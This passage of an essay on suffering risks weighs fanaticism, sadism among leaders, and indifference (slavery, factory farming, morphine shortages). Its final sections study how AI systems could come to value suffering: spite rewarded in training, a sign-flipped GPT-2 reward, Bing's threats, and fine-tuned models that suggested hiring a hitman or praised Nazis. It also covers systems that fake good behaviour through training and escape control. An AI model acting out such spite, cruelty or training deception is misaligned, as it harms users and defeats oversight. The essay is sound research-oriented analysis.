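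The anthropologist Alexander Hinton puts more weight on revenge. In *Why Did They Kill?* (2005) he describes a Cambodian idea of disproportionate revenge, "a head for an eye", and argues that the Khmer Rouge turned it against whole classes of people. If he is right, some perpetrators did want their enemies to suffer, and ideology determined who counted as an enemy. The two accounts are compatible, since a prison's staff can act out of fear and careerism while its leaders want revenge. But excessive violence alone doesn't show that perpetrators wanted suffering, because people also use more violence than they need when they overestimate how well it works, when they compete to look loyal, or when nobody stops them.

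Some cases are harder to explain in this way. When the Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive in 2015, it presented the method as fitting retaliation for air strikes. It also filmed the killing, so terror and recruitment were motives too. In 2023 IranWire reported a former official's claim that Iranian guards had raped virgin prisoners before their execution to keep them out of paradise. If the claim is true, the guards, or those who gave them the order, wanted not only to eliminate opponents but to harm them even after death.

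### What fanaticism adds to the argument about rarity

If a hundred rulers were picked at random, as in the earlier calculation, fanatics would almost never form a majority, even if one person in ten were a fanatic. But a party chooses its leaders partly for their beliefs, and all hundred rulers may come from one party. If that party is fanatical, nearly all of them may be too, and a majority vote would not stop them. Individual sadists have no comparable way of finding one another and agreeing on a victim.

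Althaus and colleagues estimate that between 500 million and one billion people, or 6 to 12% of humanity, are fanatics, using support for violence as their main sign of fanaticism. The estimate includes 200 to 250 million Christians and around 400 million Muslims. The Muslim figure is largely based on surveys finding that about 350 million support the death penalty for leaving Islam. The estimate is probably too high for the present purpose, because people who tell a pollster that violence in defence of their faith is sometimes justified may have self-defence in mind, and few of the surveys measured all three features together. Althaus and colleagues say that the total depends heavily on where one draws the line. Fanatics also hold much less power than one would expect from their numbers. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, the only three authoritarian states that the paper considers clearly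 fanatical, have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

Fanatical values may be more dangerous than sadistic ones in other ways too. The authors think many people with dark traits wish they were different, while fanatics are more likely to approve of their own hatred on reflection. They also suspect a sadist's wishes are mostly selfish and opportunistic, so others could buy him off, whereas a fanatic's wishes are principled and can grow with his resources. Unlike a sadist, a fanatic may also want people to suffer even if he will never hear about it, if he thinks they deserve it.

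These are impressions rather than findings, and some history suggests the opposite. Hitler and Stalin led movements that regarded each other as enemies, yet they cooperated for almost two years. Most Germans who had supported Nazism stopped defending it in public within a few years of losing the war. Some only kept quiet, but few went on fighting. Beliefs that a party teaches can fade when the party falls, perhaps faster than a person's taste for cruelty does. If a fanatical regime never fell, its followers' beliefs would not have that chance to fade.

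## Do cruel or ruthless people gain power more often than others?

Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology, but they did far less harm. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses this comparison to argue that a leader's personality matters as well as his beliefs, at least in autocracies. If so, premise 3 of the argument about rarity is very important. It assumes that people who want suffering are no more likely than others to win great power. The evidence suggests that narcissists rise more often than other people, and psychopaths only slightly more often. There is hardly any direct evidence about sadists.

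### Why malevolent people might rise

Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of the dark traits. These are the few who would enjoy watching someone being tortured, or would kill old friends to secure their own position. Common behavior, such as flattering the boss or enjoying a rival politician's minor embarrassment, doesn't qualify. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people often gain power, and their examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Mussolini, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot.

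One reason may be that malevolent people try harder to gain power. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people are often obsessed with power or fame. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* describes three experiments (with 141, 238 and 602 participants) in which people high in dark traits became more hostile when they felt unsure of themselves, and this hostility made them keener to lead.

These traits may also help people who seek power to get it. A person who feels no guilt can more easily lie to and betray others, and *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?* cites research linking psychopathy to charisma and a good presentation style. Althaus and Baumann think the advantage is greatest in politically unstable countries without the rule of law, because people who are reluctant to murder their rivals tend to lose to people who aren't. They think democracies probably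 select for more trustworthy leaders.

They also collect evidence that some of the worst dictators enjoyed cruelty. Executioners used piano wire to hang men who had plotted to kill Hitler in 1944, and filmed their deaths. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. Mao is said to have taken pleasure in watching torture.

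Some of this evidence is weak. Speer spent years after the war improving his reputation, and he had good reason to make Hitler look monstrous. The story about Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many specialists have accused of using its sources selectively. Even if Speer told the truth, the men Hitler watched had tried to kill him, so he may have enjoyed revenge more than suffering as such. Stalin may have wanted to terrify the families.

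Althaus and Baumann warn that journalists and historians may see more signs of a malevolent personality in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good, even when both showed the same signs. They also name rulers who governed fairly well within autocratic systems and seem to have had kinder personalities: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. But Atatürk's government killed thousands of people in Dersim in 1937 and 1938, so a Kurdish historian might class him with the malevolent leaders instead. Juan Carlos and Marcus Aurelius didn't have to compete for power, because the previous ruler had chosen each of them as his successor.

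A list of dictators also can't show how much malevolence helps people gain power. To learn that, we would need to know how many malevolent people and how many kinder people tried and failed.

### How much difference an advantage makes

Suppose 1% of people have some trait and are five times as likely as anyone else to become leaders. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the trait and 99,000 don't. If one in a thousand people without the trait becomes a leader, that makes 99 leaders. Five in a thousand people with the trait become leaders, which adds 5. So 5 of the 104 leaders, or about 4.8%, have the trait. If people with the trait were 20 times as likely to become leaders, they would be 20 of 119 leaders, or about 17%.

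If a share *p* of the population has the trait and those people are *k* times as likely as others to reach the top, then by Bayes' rule their share of leaders is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). The table gives the result for some invented values of *p* and *k*.

| Share of the population with the trait | 5 times as likely | 20 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 17% | 50% |
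| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

For a trait found in one person in a thousand to turn up in one ruler in ten, people with it would have to be 111 times as likely as others to gain power. If one person in a million has an unconditional preference for suffering, then even with a hundredfold advantage in gaining power, only about one ruler in 10,000 would have it.

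Smaller advantages in gaining power matter more when many people hold power separately. Suppose a hundred rulers each controlled part of the universe. The chance that at least one of them had a trait found in 1 in 100 people would be about 63%, but if people with that trait were five times as likely to gain power, it would be over 99%.

### Psychopaths in the boardroom

Journalists often repeat that psychopaths are about four times as common among senior executives as in the general population, as in Quartz's *How to tell if your coworker is an everyday sadist*. The claim probably comes from a 2010 study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, in which about 4% of 203 managers and executives scored above the usual cut-off for psychopathy, compared with roughly 1% of the public. But that 4% is only eight people, so the true share could easily be anything from 2% to 8%. The sample also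 wasn't random, because the managers' companies had put them forward for development programmes.

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 independent samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Leaders with these tendencies were also slightly less effective. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that "there is simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. The correlation with becoming a leader was present among men but almost absent among women. Nearly all dictators have been men, so the figure for men is probably more relevant here.

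Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and success in gaining power can matter at the very top. Suppose that both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.1, which psychologists conventionally call weak. The most psychopathic 1% of people would then make up about 2% of the most powerful 1%, but about 3% of the most powerful one in a million. If the correlation were 0.3, they would make up about 19% of that smaller group.

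However, Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curved relationships between psychopathic tendencies and leadership. Two of them wrote for SPSP that leaders may be most effective at a certain level of these tendencies, because boldness helps with difficult decisions while recklessness and nastiness don't. If something similar is true of gaining power, extreme psychopaths would do worse than a calculation based on bell curves implies.

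The result also depends on what researchers count as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that in the meta-analysis psychopathy correlated with measures like the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with how much their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopaths may be better at getting appointed than at winning over the people around them, or they may exaggerate their careers on questionnaires.

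The link is clearer for narcissism. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no more effective in the role. Extraversion explained the advantage, so people may simply be choosing someone talkative and confident. Most extraverts are not cruel, so this finding gives little reason to expect committees to favour cruelty.

Ruthlessness may even be a handicap in ordinary jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy did their jobs worse. A company that promotes people for good work would therefore tend to hold them back, but a party fighting a civil war doesn't give out power that way.

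More recent research hasn't settled the question. According to PsyPost's *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, Marbut and colleagues combined 163 samples totaling 510,925 participants. But they studied outcomes ranging from leadership style to followers' well-being, which seem mostly to concern what leaders do once in power. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of dark traits at work, criticizes most studies for asking people about themselves at a single point in time. Such studies can't show whether a trait helped someone rise or grew after the promotion.

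Clever manipulators can also lie on self-reports. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide their malevolence, and that researchers rarely meet them because many studies of psychopaths use prisoners. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. If the most successful malevolent people are also the best at hiding it, the measured correlations are too low. That may well be true, but one could make the same argument if the measured correlations were zero, so it isn't a reason to assume a large advantage.

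### Rating autocrats from a distance

Studies of managers are weak evidence about dictators, and dictators don't fill in personality questionnaires. In 2020 the political scientists Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used experts' ratings of politicians instead. According to Althaus and Baumann's summary of the study, politicians with autocratic tendencies scored significantly higher on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the average politician. Many of these autocrats had won a majority of the votes, so their voters either hadn't noticed these traits or didn't mind them. Althaus and Baumann also raise the possibility that some voters want their leaders to be at least moderately malevolent.

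This evidence is more relevant to the question than studies of companies, but the ratings are much less reliable than a psychologist's interview. Most experts have presumably never met the politicians they rate and know them only from news coverage, including coverage of the actions that make someone an autocrat. If a president jails a journalist, an expert may rate him as callous for that reason, and autocrats then score as callous in the study. Althaus and Baumann describe the experts' assessments as potentially biased.

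The three traits in the study don't include sadism, the trait that matters most for deliberate suffering. Even perfectly accurate ratings could show only that autocrats are vain, manipulative and cold.

### Ruthlessness without sadism

A ruthless person is willing to harm others whenever it is useful. Anyone who gained power by having his rivals shot is ruthless almost by definition, but he may have taken no pleasure in it. Once secure, he might spend his wealth on palaces and statues, and he would have no reason to torture anyone. A defender of MacAskill's argument can therefore accept that struggles for power favour the ruthless, and say that premise 3 concerns only people who want suffering for its own sake.

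This reply fails only if sadism tends to accompany the traits that help people gain power, which it does to some extent. The middle column below shows correlations between sadism and the other dark traits from a 2017 paper by Plouffe and colleagues, as reported in Knowt's *Leadership and Personality*, a set of study notes. The last column illustrates what those correlations would imply if every trait followed a bell curve.

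| Trait | Correlation with sadism | Share of the top 1% for this trait who are also in the top 1% for sadism |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.23 | About 4% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.32 | About 6% |
| Psychopathy | 0.66 | About 23% |

So selecting for narcissists would produce a few more sadists than choosing leaders at random, and selecting for psychopaths would produce many more. But the evidence that a trait helps people become leaders is strongest for narcissism, and psychopathy seems to help only a little. On these figures, about a quarter of extreme psychopaths would be extreme sadists. The 0.66 is probably too high, because the questionnaire's statements about empathy partly measure psychopathy.

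Sadism might even be a disadvantage in a struggle for power, since someone who hurts people for fun makes enemies that a merely ruthless person would avoid making. The Roman emperor Caligula enjoyed humiliating people, and according to ancient writers one of his favourite targets was Cassius Chaerea, an officer of his guard. Chaerea helped to murder him in AD 41, less than four years into his reign.

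But this protects us only from sadists who can't control themselves. Althaus and Baumann point out that a standard clinical checklist for psychopathy has two parts. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. They think people who score high on the first part and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. A long struggle for power would tend to eliminate the impulsive ones. It would do much less to eliminate someone who enjoys cruelty but can wait until he has won to act on it.

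A ruthless ruler who doesn't enjoy cruelty may also give power to people who do. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police from 1938, beat prisoners himself and raped many women. Stalin presumably valued him for his effectiveness and kept him for 15 years, however much he knew about this. If we considered only rulers' motives, we would miss people like Beria. But he personally abused far fewer people than the system he ran did, and a ruler has a reason to restrain such a man once his cruelty wastes resources or causes embarrassment. His cruelty is unlikely to reach an astronomical scale unless the ruler gives him control of large resources of his own.

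### Does power make people cruel?

So far we have assumed that cruel rulers were already cruel before they gained power. If power itself makes people cruel, rulers could want suffering more often than other people do even if cruel people were no more likely to gain power, and premise 3 would be falsely reassuring.

Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite two studies. In one, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more power took more for themselves at the group's expense. This behavior is greedy, but it is weak evidence of cruelty. In the other, Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues found that people with more power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while people with more control over their own lives were less so. Aggression is closer to cruelty, but the participants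 had ordinary amounts of power, and the aggressive ones may have sought power because they were aggressive.

Baumeister and Campbell suggest that torturers can come to enjoy what first disgusted them, which would be another way for power to produce cruelty. This applies only to rulers who watch or take part, and many have ordered terrible things without seeing the victims.

Rulers who inherit power are a useful comparison because, as Althaus and Baumann note, hereditary monarchy doesn't select for malevolence, so they should be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. If they turned out to be cruel much more often than other people, the likely cause would be power or growing up at court. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, and doing so would be difficult because the evidence about most monarchs comes from flatterers and enemies.

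Nero and Caligula, the emperors MacAskill told 80,000 Hours he would not want to see with powerful AI, both got power through their families. Caligula succeeded his great-uncle Tiberius at 24. Nero became emperor at 16, after his mother, Agrippina, had done most of the scheming. Ancient writers say that both began well and grew worse, as we would expect if unchecked power brings out cruelty. But those writers liked to tell such stories, and both emperors had quarrelled with the senatorial class that wrote the histories. Still, the example suggests that a cruel person can gain power without any advantage in the struggle for it, because a system gives one person so much power without checking who he is.

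In a January 2020 interview that Althaus and Baumann quote, MacAskill called autocracy "the default mode for almost everyone in history" and said that he gets quite worried about it. He added that even if AI systems don't take over the world, some individual still could. In 2022 he argued that hardly anyone pursues the bad because it is bad. His argument makes it unlikely that any particular ruler wants suffering for its own sake, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a world with a single ruler depends on what that one person wants.

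## Can great suffering be caused without anyone valuing it?

A ruler who takes no pleasure in cruelty can still cause enormous suffering in pursuit of another goal if he doesn't mind that others suffer for it. This argument, the reply from indifference, is an objection to the broad conclusion that s-risks of every kind are too improbable to worry about, but not to MacAskill's conclusion about deliberate suffering.

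MacAskill came close to that broader conclusion, without drawing it, when he agreed in his interview with 80,000 Hours that indifference plus some altruism would work out well enough on average. But an s-risk can occur even when the average is good. In Althaus and Gloor's example, 10²⁵ miserable individuals hardly affect the average because 10³⁵ others are happy.

### Workers, game characters and experimental subjects

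Slavery is a clear historical case of great suffering caused in pursuit of something else. DiGiovanni notes that, except in corporal punishment, slaveholders mostly didn't intend the suffering they caused, and permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration. An overseer who whips a man to make him pick more cotton does intend the pain, but would stop if the man worked just as hard without it. A plantation could therefore produce both incidental and agential harm even if nobody on it valued suffering for its own sake.

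MacAskill worries that something similar could happen to digital minds. AI models are property today, and he told 80,000 Hours that by default they will remain property indefinitely, even if some come to have feelings. If the people in charge also saw nothing wrong with slavery, the vast majority of beings could be slaves, "and not necessarily happy ones". They might suffer for ordinary economic reasons. Baumann suggests that, since animals evolved to learn from pain, digital minds might also learn faster from a mix of pleasant and unpleasant signals than from pleasant ones alone.

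As West (2017) explains in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, technology has already made indifference more harmful in factory farming. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors to prevent vitamin D deficiency, but synthetic vitamins allowed them to keep the birds inside for life. Antibiotics also allowed farmers to pack chickens so densely that the average American chicken has about two thirds of a sheet of paper to stand on.

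Entertainment could also cause great suffering without anyone valuing it. Baumann points out that people have long enjoyed watching violence, from gladiator fights to public executions. The characters in today's violent video games feel nothing, but future characters might. A commenter on West's post thought that the easiest way to build a realistic historical or fantasy world might be to fill it with conscious characters. With enough computing power, a very small fraction of people playing such games could cause an astronomical amount of suffering.

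Whether these players would count as cruel depends on what they want. Suppose a company offered two versions of a game, one with characters who feel pain and one with characters who only behave as if they do. A player who bought whichever was cheaper would be indifferent to the pain, while one who paid extra for real pain would be a sadist in Foulkes's sense, and the harm he caused would be agential. Many Romans in the Colosseum would probably have complained if actors had replaced the gladiators, though some may have cared more about the danger and skill than the pain.

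Researchers might also create suffering to learn something. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that runs detailed simulations of how life evolves to predict how other intelligent species might behave, so that it can avoid harmful encounters with them. Each simulation contains generations of animals that starve or get eaten. The researchers could remove the suffering, but that would take effort and might make the results less accurate. Baumann counts the suffering in such experiments as incidental. That seems right when pain is just part of the simulated world, but less so when pain is what the researchers are studying. A scientist who tortures simulated people to find out when they give in intends the torture, even if curiosity is his only motive.

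### Torture and threats as tools

An agent without cruel values can still be cruel deliberately, as a means to something else. A government that tortures one dissident to frighten a thousand others needs the dissident to suffer, or at least needs people to believe that the dissident is suffering. Such torture is intended, as is carrying out a threat, so on a large enough scale it would be an agential s-risk.

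The argument from rarity doesn't apply to suffering inflicted as a means to something else. Its first three premises concern people who want suffering for its own sake. Even if no such people existed, a ruler who wanted obedience would still have a reason to torture whenever torture worked. Only the fourth premise excludes these cases, and it assumes that they won't happen on an astronomical scale. That may be true, because torture is an inefficient way to control people or because advanced societies will be good at settling conflicts. But those are claims about incentives and bargaining, and a survey of how many people are sadists gives no evidence for them.

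A person's kindness can make threats against them more useful. In MacAskill's example, Alice's threat to mistreat animals would gain her nothing if Bob didn't care about them. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A law against threats might prevent this, but they are not sure that all the parties would agree to one or that it would last.

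### Will people engineer unwanted suffering away?

Optimists answer the argument from indifference by pointing out that suffering nobody wants is only an unwelcome side effect. West, who credits this answer to an anonymous friend, says that people are "not evil, just lazy". They cause suffering when it saves them effort, but he thinks the easiest solutions of the future mostly won't involve any. Growing meat without a conscious animal should eventually be more efficient than raising one, and a robot that feels nothing can plough a field. Trucks have already replaced mules that farmers used to beat.

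West also thinks that a little concern about suffering is enough to decide the outcome. Some people pay more for eggs or chocolate they believe involve less cruelty, and he knows of no large group that pays more for extra cruelty. As the price of avoiding suffering falls, more people should be willing to pay it. He doesn't claim that this disproves concerns about s-risks, only that a bad outcome would have to run against this tendency.

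The weakest step in the argument is the claim that efficient solutions don't involve suffering. Commenters on the post replied that suffering might be useful for learning, or for motivating and punishing digital minds. DiGiovanni considers it an open question how feasible it is to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. He thinks an s-risk from forced digital labour is unlikely by default if this is very easy, but if it is hard, some people in power may not think it worth the trouble.

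Even if West is right about the trend, total suffering could still grow. Suppose the share of beings who suffer terribly fell from one in ten to one in a million while the population grew a billionfold. The number of beings who suffer terribly would then increase ten-thousandfold.

The historical evidence for West's view is also weaker than he suggests. He says that industrialisation arguably ended slavery in the United States by making it unnecessary for creating wealth in much of the country. But MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that historians mostly see abolition as a cultural change, and that the idea that economics determined it is "very, very out of fashion". The Netherlands was arguably the first modern economy, yet Dutch petitions against slavery attracted hardly any signatures. MacAskill thinks we could easily have had today's technology alongside widespread slavery. If he is right,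 slavery ended largely because people campaigned against it. A commenter made a similar point about cultured meat, which he thinks was started by people worried about animals, not by people looking for cheaper meat.

A small minority of such people could still achieve a lot by trading with everyone else, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to help digital minds if improving their welfare is cheap enough. How cheap depends on how much the minority can spend. Suppose the whole economy is spent on running digital workers, and people who care about these workers control 1% of all resources and spend a tenth of that, or 0.1% of the total, on treating them better. If decent treatment adds 0.05% to the cost of a worker, they can pay for every worker. If it adds 5%, they can pay for about one in fifty.

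The minority may not become more generous as it gets richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away only around $50 billion, or 6%. They regard this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't raise the share that people spend on altruism. Paying owners to treat their workers well would also give the owners a reason to threaten mistreatment.

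### Morphine and piglets

Cancer pain is a good test of the optimists' answer, because almost nobody wants it and a cheap drug relieves much of it. In 2017 the Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief reported that more than 61 million people a year experience serious suffering from illness or injury that such care could ease. Over 80% of this suffering occurs in low- and middle-income countries. The US had more than 40,000 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent for each patient who needed palliative care, while Haiti and Nigeria had less than one milligram.

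The commission estimated that supplying all the missing morphine would cost $145 million a year if every country paid the lowest retail prices. Supplying just the children under 15 in low-income countries would cost $1 million. In the University of Miami's *A global pain crisis* (2017), Felicia Knaul, who co-chaired the commission, compared the $145 million with the $100 billion that governments spend each year on enforcing drug prohibition, which is about 700 times as much.

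Prescribing the drug, storing it safely and looking after the patient add to the cost. But the commission's full package of medicines, equipment and staff would still cost only about $2.16 per inhabitant per year in a low-income country.

Eight years later, Rosa, Knaul and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards opioid access without excess* that governments had made little progress, and estimated that more than 70 million people had such suffering. Manufacturers earn little from generic morphine and fear being sued, so they limit production. Officials worry about addiction, and the opioid epidemic in North America has made them more cautious. Small and poor countries often pay more for morphine than rich ones because they have less bargaining power.

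An optimist could reply that this is a failure of coordination, which people with much better technology and advice would solve. Rich countries did make morphine available to their own patients, and fear of addiction, unlike a wish to save money, is a real reason for caution. But morphine is cheap and off patent, and the World Health Organization has listed it as an essential medicine since 1977. West's argument needs people to remove suffering once it costs little to do so, and here they haven't for decades. The patients also have families and governments who can speak up for them, while digital workers might have only their owners.

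Farmers often castrate piglets without pain relief, and fear of addiction can't explain that. They castrate most male piglets to avoid boar taint, an unpleasant smell and taste in the meat. According to *Pros and Cons of Alternatives to Piglet Castration*, a painkiller given by the farmer costs about €0.30 per pig. It relieves the pain after the operation but not during it, and relieving both can cost up to €4 if a vet does it. EU law requires pain relief only for piglets more than a week old. According to *Effect of two methods and two anaesthetics for local anaesthesia of piglets*, farmers, retailers and animal welfare groups agreed voluntarily in 2010 that all piglets should get prolonged pain relief from January 2012. But *Welfare of pigs on farm* cites a 2016 survey of 18 countries which estimated that about 40% of piglets got only a painkiller and 5% got a painkiller and an anaesthetic,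 so more than half apparently got no painkiller.

Farmers in Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden consistently gave piglets pain relief, and they tended to find it more practical than farmers in countries where the law didn't require it. Germany has banned castration without anaesthesia since January 2021, according to *Local Anesthesia in Piglets Undergoing Castration*. Laws like this depend on voters or legislators who care about pigs. A single indifferent ruler would have no reason to pass one unless somebody paid him to.

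## Could AI systems come to value suffering or punishment themselves?

Like the indifferent ruler, an AI system whose goal had nothing to do with people might cause suffering as a by-product, but it would have no reason to want suffering for its own sake. A sceptic can conclude that cruel values should be even rarer among AI systems than among humans, because evolution gave people anger, envy and a taste for revenge, and an arbitrary goal includes none of these. Every goal that rewards suffering also has an opposite that penalises it, and most possible goals don't refer to suffering at all.

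Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar point in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He calls an outcome worse than everyone's quick death a hyperexistential risk. He thinks most simple goals would lead a powerful AI system to rearrange the universe in a way that kills us. To keep people alive in torment, the system would have to single out that outcome, so he calls such catastrophes "a much smaller target".

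An AI system's goals will not be random, because developers train these systems on human writing and human judgements, and sometimes in contests with other AI systems. Training could reward spite, an error could reverse a goal learned from people, or a system could pick up a cruel character from its training text. Researchers have found it easy to make language models (the systems behind chatbots) give cruel answers, and they have made some models choose harmful actions. However, nobody seems to have shown that a model has a lasting preference for suffering.

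A cruel answer from an AI system is much weaker evidence that it values suffering than a lasting preference for suffering would be. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor counts a system as having a preference for a consequence if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely.

### How training could reward spite

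Macé and colleagues describe several ways training could produce a system that wants to frustrate others. The simplest is to reward relative success. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, start with 10 points each, and each can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. The table gives A's final points first and B's second.

| | B leaves A alone | B harms A |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
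| A harms B | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

If developers reward agents for the points they end up with, A never gains by harming B, because doing so lowers A's score by one point whatever B does. If the developers instead keep whichever agent has more points and discard the other, A wins by harming a peaceful B, and loses if it stays peaceful while B harms it. Training would then push both agents towards harming, and they would end up with 6 points each instead of 10.

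But this kind of training doesn't necessarily produce spite. An agent that only wants to win behaves the same way during training, and it would have no reason to harm anyone once the contest was over. The example also depends on having only two agents. A third agent that stayed out of the fight would finish with 10 points and beat A, which has 9. In a contest with thousands of agents, one that gave up points to hurt a single rival would usually fall behind.

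Spite can earn an agent more points even when developers count only that agent's own points. Suppose two agents want the same 10 points. If both yield, they get 5 each. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets all 10. If both insist, they fight and lose 5 each. Now suppose A is spiteful, and counts each point B gains as losing half a point and each point B loses as gaining half a point. If B insists, fighting is worth −2.5 to A and yielding is worth −5, so A will insist even if B does. An ordinary B that knows this will yield, since getting nothing is better than losing 5, and A gets all 10 points. Training that rewards points would favour A's spite even though no fight ever happened. If both agents were spiteful in this way, they would fight and lose 5 points each.

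This works only if B can tell that A is spiteful. Macé and colleagues note that in game-theoretic models, evolution doesn't favour spiteful preferences when other players can't observe them.

Training could also favour harsh punishment. In a repeated game, an agent might follow a "grim trigger" policy, cooperating until the other player cheats once and then punishing forever. If all the agents in training have learned to cooperate, nobody sets off the punishment, so this agent earns exactly as much as one that would punish cheating mildly, and nothing in training discourages the harsher policy. Macé and colleagues add that a plain wish to harm cheats may be simpler for a system to learn than working out which punishments deter. A system with that wish would be like the retributive ruler, but with no sense of proportion.

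A system could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it gains them nothing. Retributive wishes are common in humans, so human conversations and judgements probably contain plenty of examples. Macé and colleagues suggest filtering such examples out, scoring agents on absolute performance, and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. But they want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and it is hard to tell from a single punishment whether the motive was deterrence or vengeance. A system that others knew to be less spiteful might also get worse deals, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

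Macé and colleagues aren't confident that any of this would work on a system that had escaped its developers' control. A system might form a goal early in training and then behave well only to get through the rest of it. Removing spite would help in that case if developers could predict which early motives would survive in the final goal, but nobody can do this reliably.

Taylor, whose agenda was also written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists properties that would make an AI system more likely to contribute to an s-risk. Some are preferences, such as spite, vengefulness and a liking for risk. Others are tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts or recommend heavy punishments. The list also includes abilities, such as fighting on a large scale, and weaknesses, such as being unable to find a deal that suits both sides. Several of these don't involve wanting anyone to suffer.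 An AI system that liked taking risks might start a war, and carry out terrible threats during it, without having any cruel values. So the fourth premise of the argument from rarity could fail even if spite were rare in AI systems.

### Goals with the sign reversed

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would dislike. They meant to train it to write text that human raters would like, but a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so text that raters would score lower received a higher reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty that kept the text close to ordinary English, so the model still wrote fluently. Because the researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing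 else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

The model could only write text, so the harm was limited to one night of embarrassing output. But the case weakens the sceptic's argument, because a system with a reversed goal ends up at whatever its training marked as worst, rather than at a random outcome. If a far more capable system had learned everything that people care about, reversing its goal would make it seek what people most want to avoid, which might well include endless torture. That would be close to an unconditional preference for suffering, the rarest of the human motives, and it could arise even if no person had it.

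Yudkowsky therefore proposes keeping AI designs far from any that would produce such an outcome. If *V* stands for everything people value, a system that maximises *V* differs from one that minimises it by a single minus sign, which a bug or a stray cosmic ray might introduce. Writing *V* into a system would also let blackmailers know what to threaten it with.

Developers could guard against a sign flip by adding a decoy, making the system treat some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign flipped, the system would fill the universe with those pieces of paper instead of torture chambers. But Yudkowsky thinks the system would realise that the decoy served only to invite this disaster, and would leave it out of its successors. He prefers early systems that do limited tasks and don't contain a full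 description of human values. People training such a system could give every outcome at least as bad as death the same label, "bad", so that the system never learned which were the worst.

Readers of the proposal raised two objections. One was that a system built this way would be indifferent between everyone dying and something worse. The other was that people's likes and dislikes are hard to learn separately, because finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing it with being in pain. The second objection seems stronger today, since language models train on text that includes descriptions of torture and hell. It is probably too late to keep that knowledge out of them, though a model can know what people dread without having a goal that refers to it.

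An error that reversed a system's whole goal would probably be obvious in testing. A fault that appeared only after release would be harder to catch, particularly if the system could resist correction. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a fault is. Yudkowsky argues for precautions because the outcome would be very bad and such a small target should be easy to avoid.

### Cruel characters learned from human text

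For a short time, Microsoft's Bing chatbot tended to threaten users, and it expressed jealousy of one user's wife. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains such behaviour with personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model has learned from. On this view, a model learns many characters from human writing, and later training brings out a helpful assistant assembled from them. If training reinforces one trait of a different character, that character's other traits may emerge too. According to the agenda, this account probably fits training on instructions better than training by trial and error on tasks.

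*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in 2025. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, one answer suggested hiring a hitman. Another told a bored user to look in the medicine cabinet for expired pills. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave humans.

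Another model scored the answers for harm. On eight selected questions, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

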